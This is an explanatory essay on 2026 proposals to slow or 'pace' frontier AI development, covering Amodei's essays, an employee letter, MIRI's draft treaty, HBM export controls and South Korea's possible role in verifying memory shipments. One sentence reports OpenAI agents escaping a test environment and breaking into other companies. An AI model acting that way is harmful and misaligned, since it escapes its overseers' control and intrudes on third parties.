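In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to slow or temporarily pause the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In July, employees of several leading developers used the "Pacing the Frontier" letter to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes the full letter, which does not mention memory, chips or South Korea.

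The letter appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the world might have to control the pace of AI development to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Signatories could support the letter without agreeing on what to limit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a given level of ability. Memory is an indirect tool for this, because the same hardware can produce more capable models as algorithms improve.

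In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, then for coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally for coordination with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) added five principles for American legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Neither these steps nor the principles mention memory or South Korea. Amodei's main method of verification is to have people inside the companies, who could notice better algorithms as well as larger training runs.

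Amodei rejects a complete pause and wants the United States to keep its export controls, including the HBM ban, while it seeks an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also supports three bills, including the MATCH Act, which would make allies adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. In practice, this plan would use restrictions on Korean memory to keep China behind.

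MIRI's draft would normally let members sell AI chips to one another as long as inspectors tracked them, so if China joined, Samsung and SK Hynix could probably sell it HBM again. Access to HBM would be a valuable reward for opening Chinese factories to inspectors, since Beijing has already asked Washington to relax the HBM controls. But the memory would also strengthen China's position if the agreement later collapsed. South Korea would gain sales, though Washington would have to lift the ban first.

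Some preparation could begin without a treaty. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technology. South Korea has such an institute and produces most of the world's HBM. It could ask SK Hynix and Samsung to run a trial count of one product, comparing the number of stacks they ship with the number that packaging plants use, scrap or keep in stock. The trial would show how many stacks normally go unaccounted for, which governments would need to know before relying on memory to verify an agreement.
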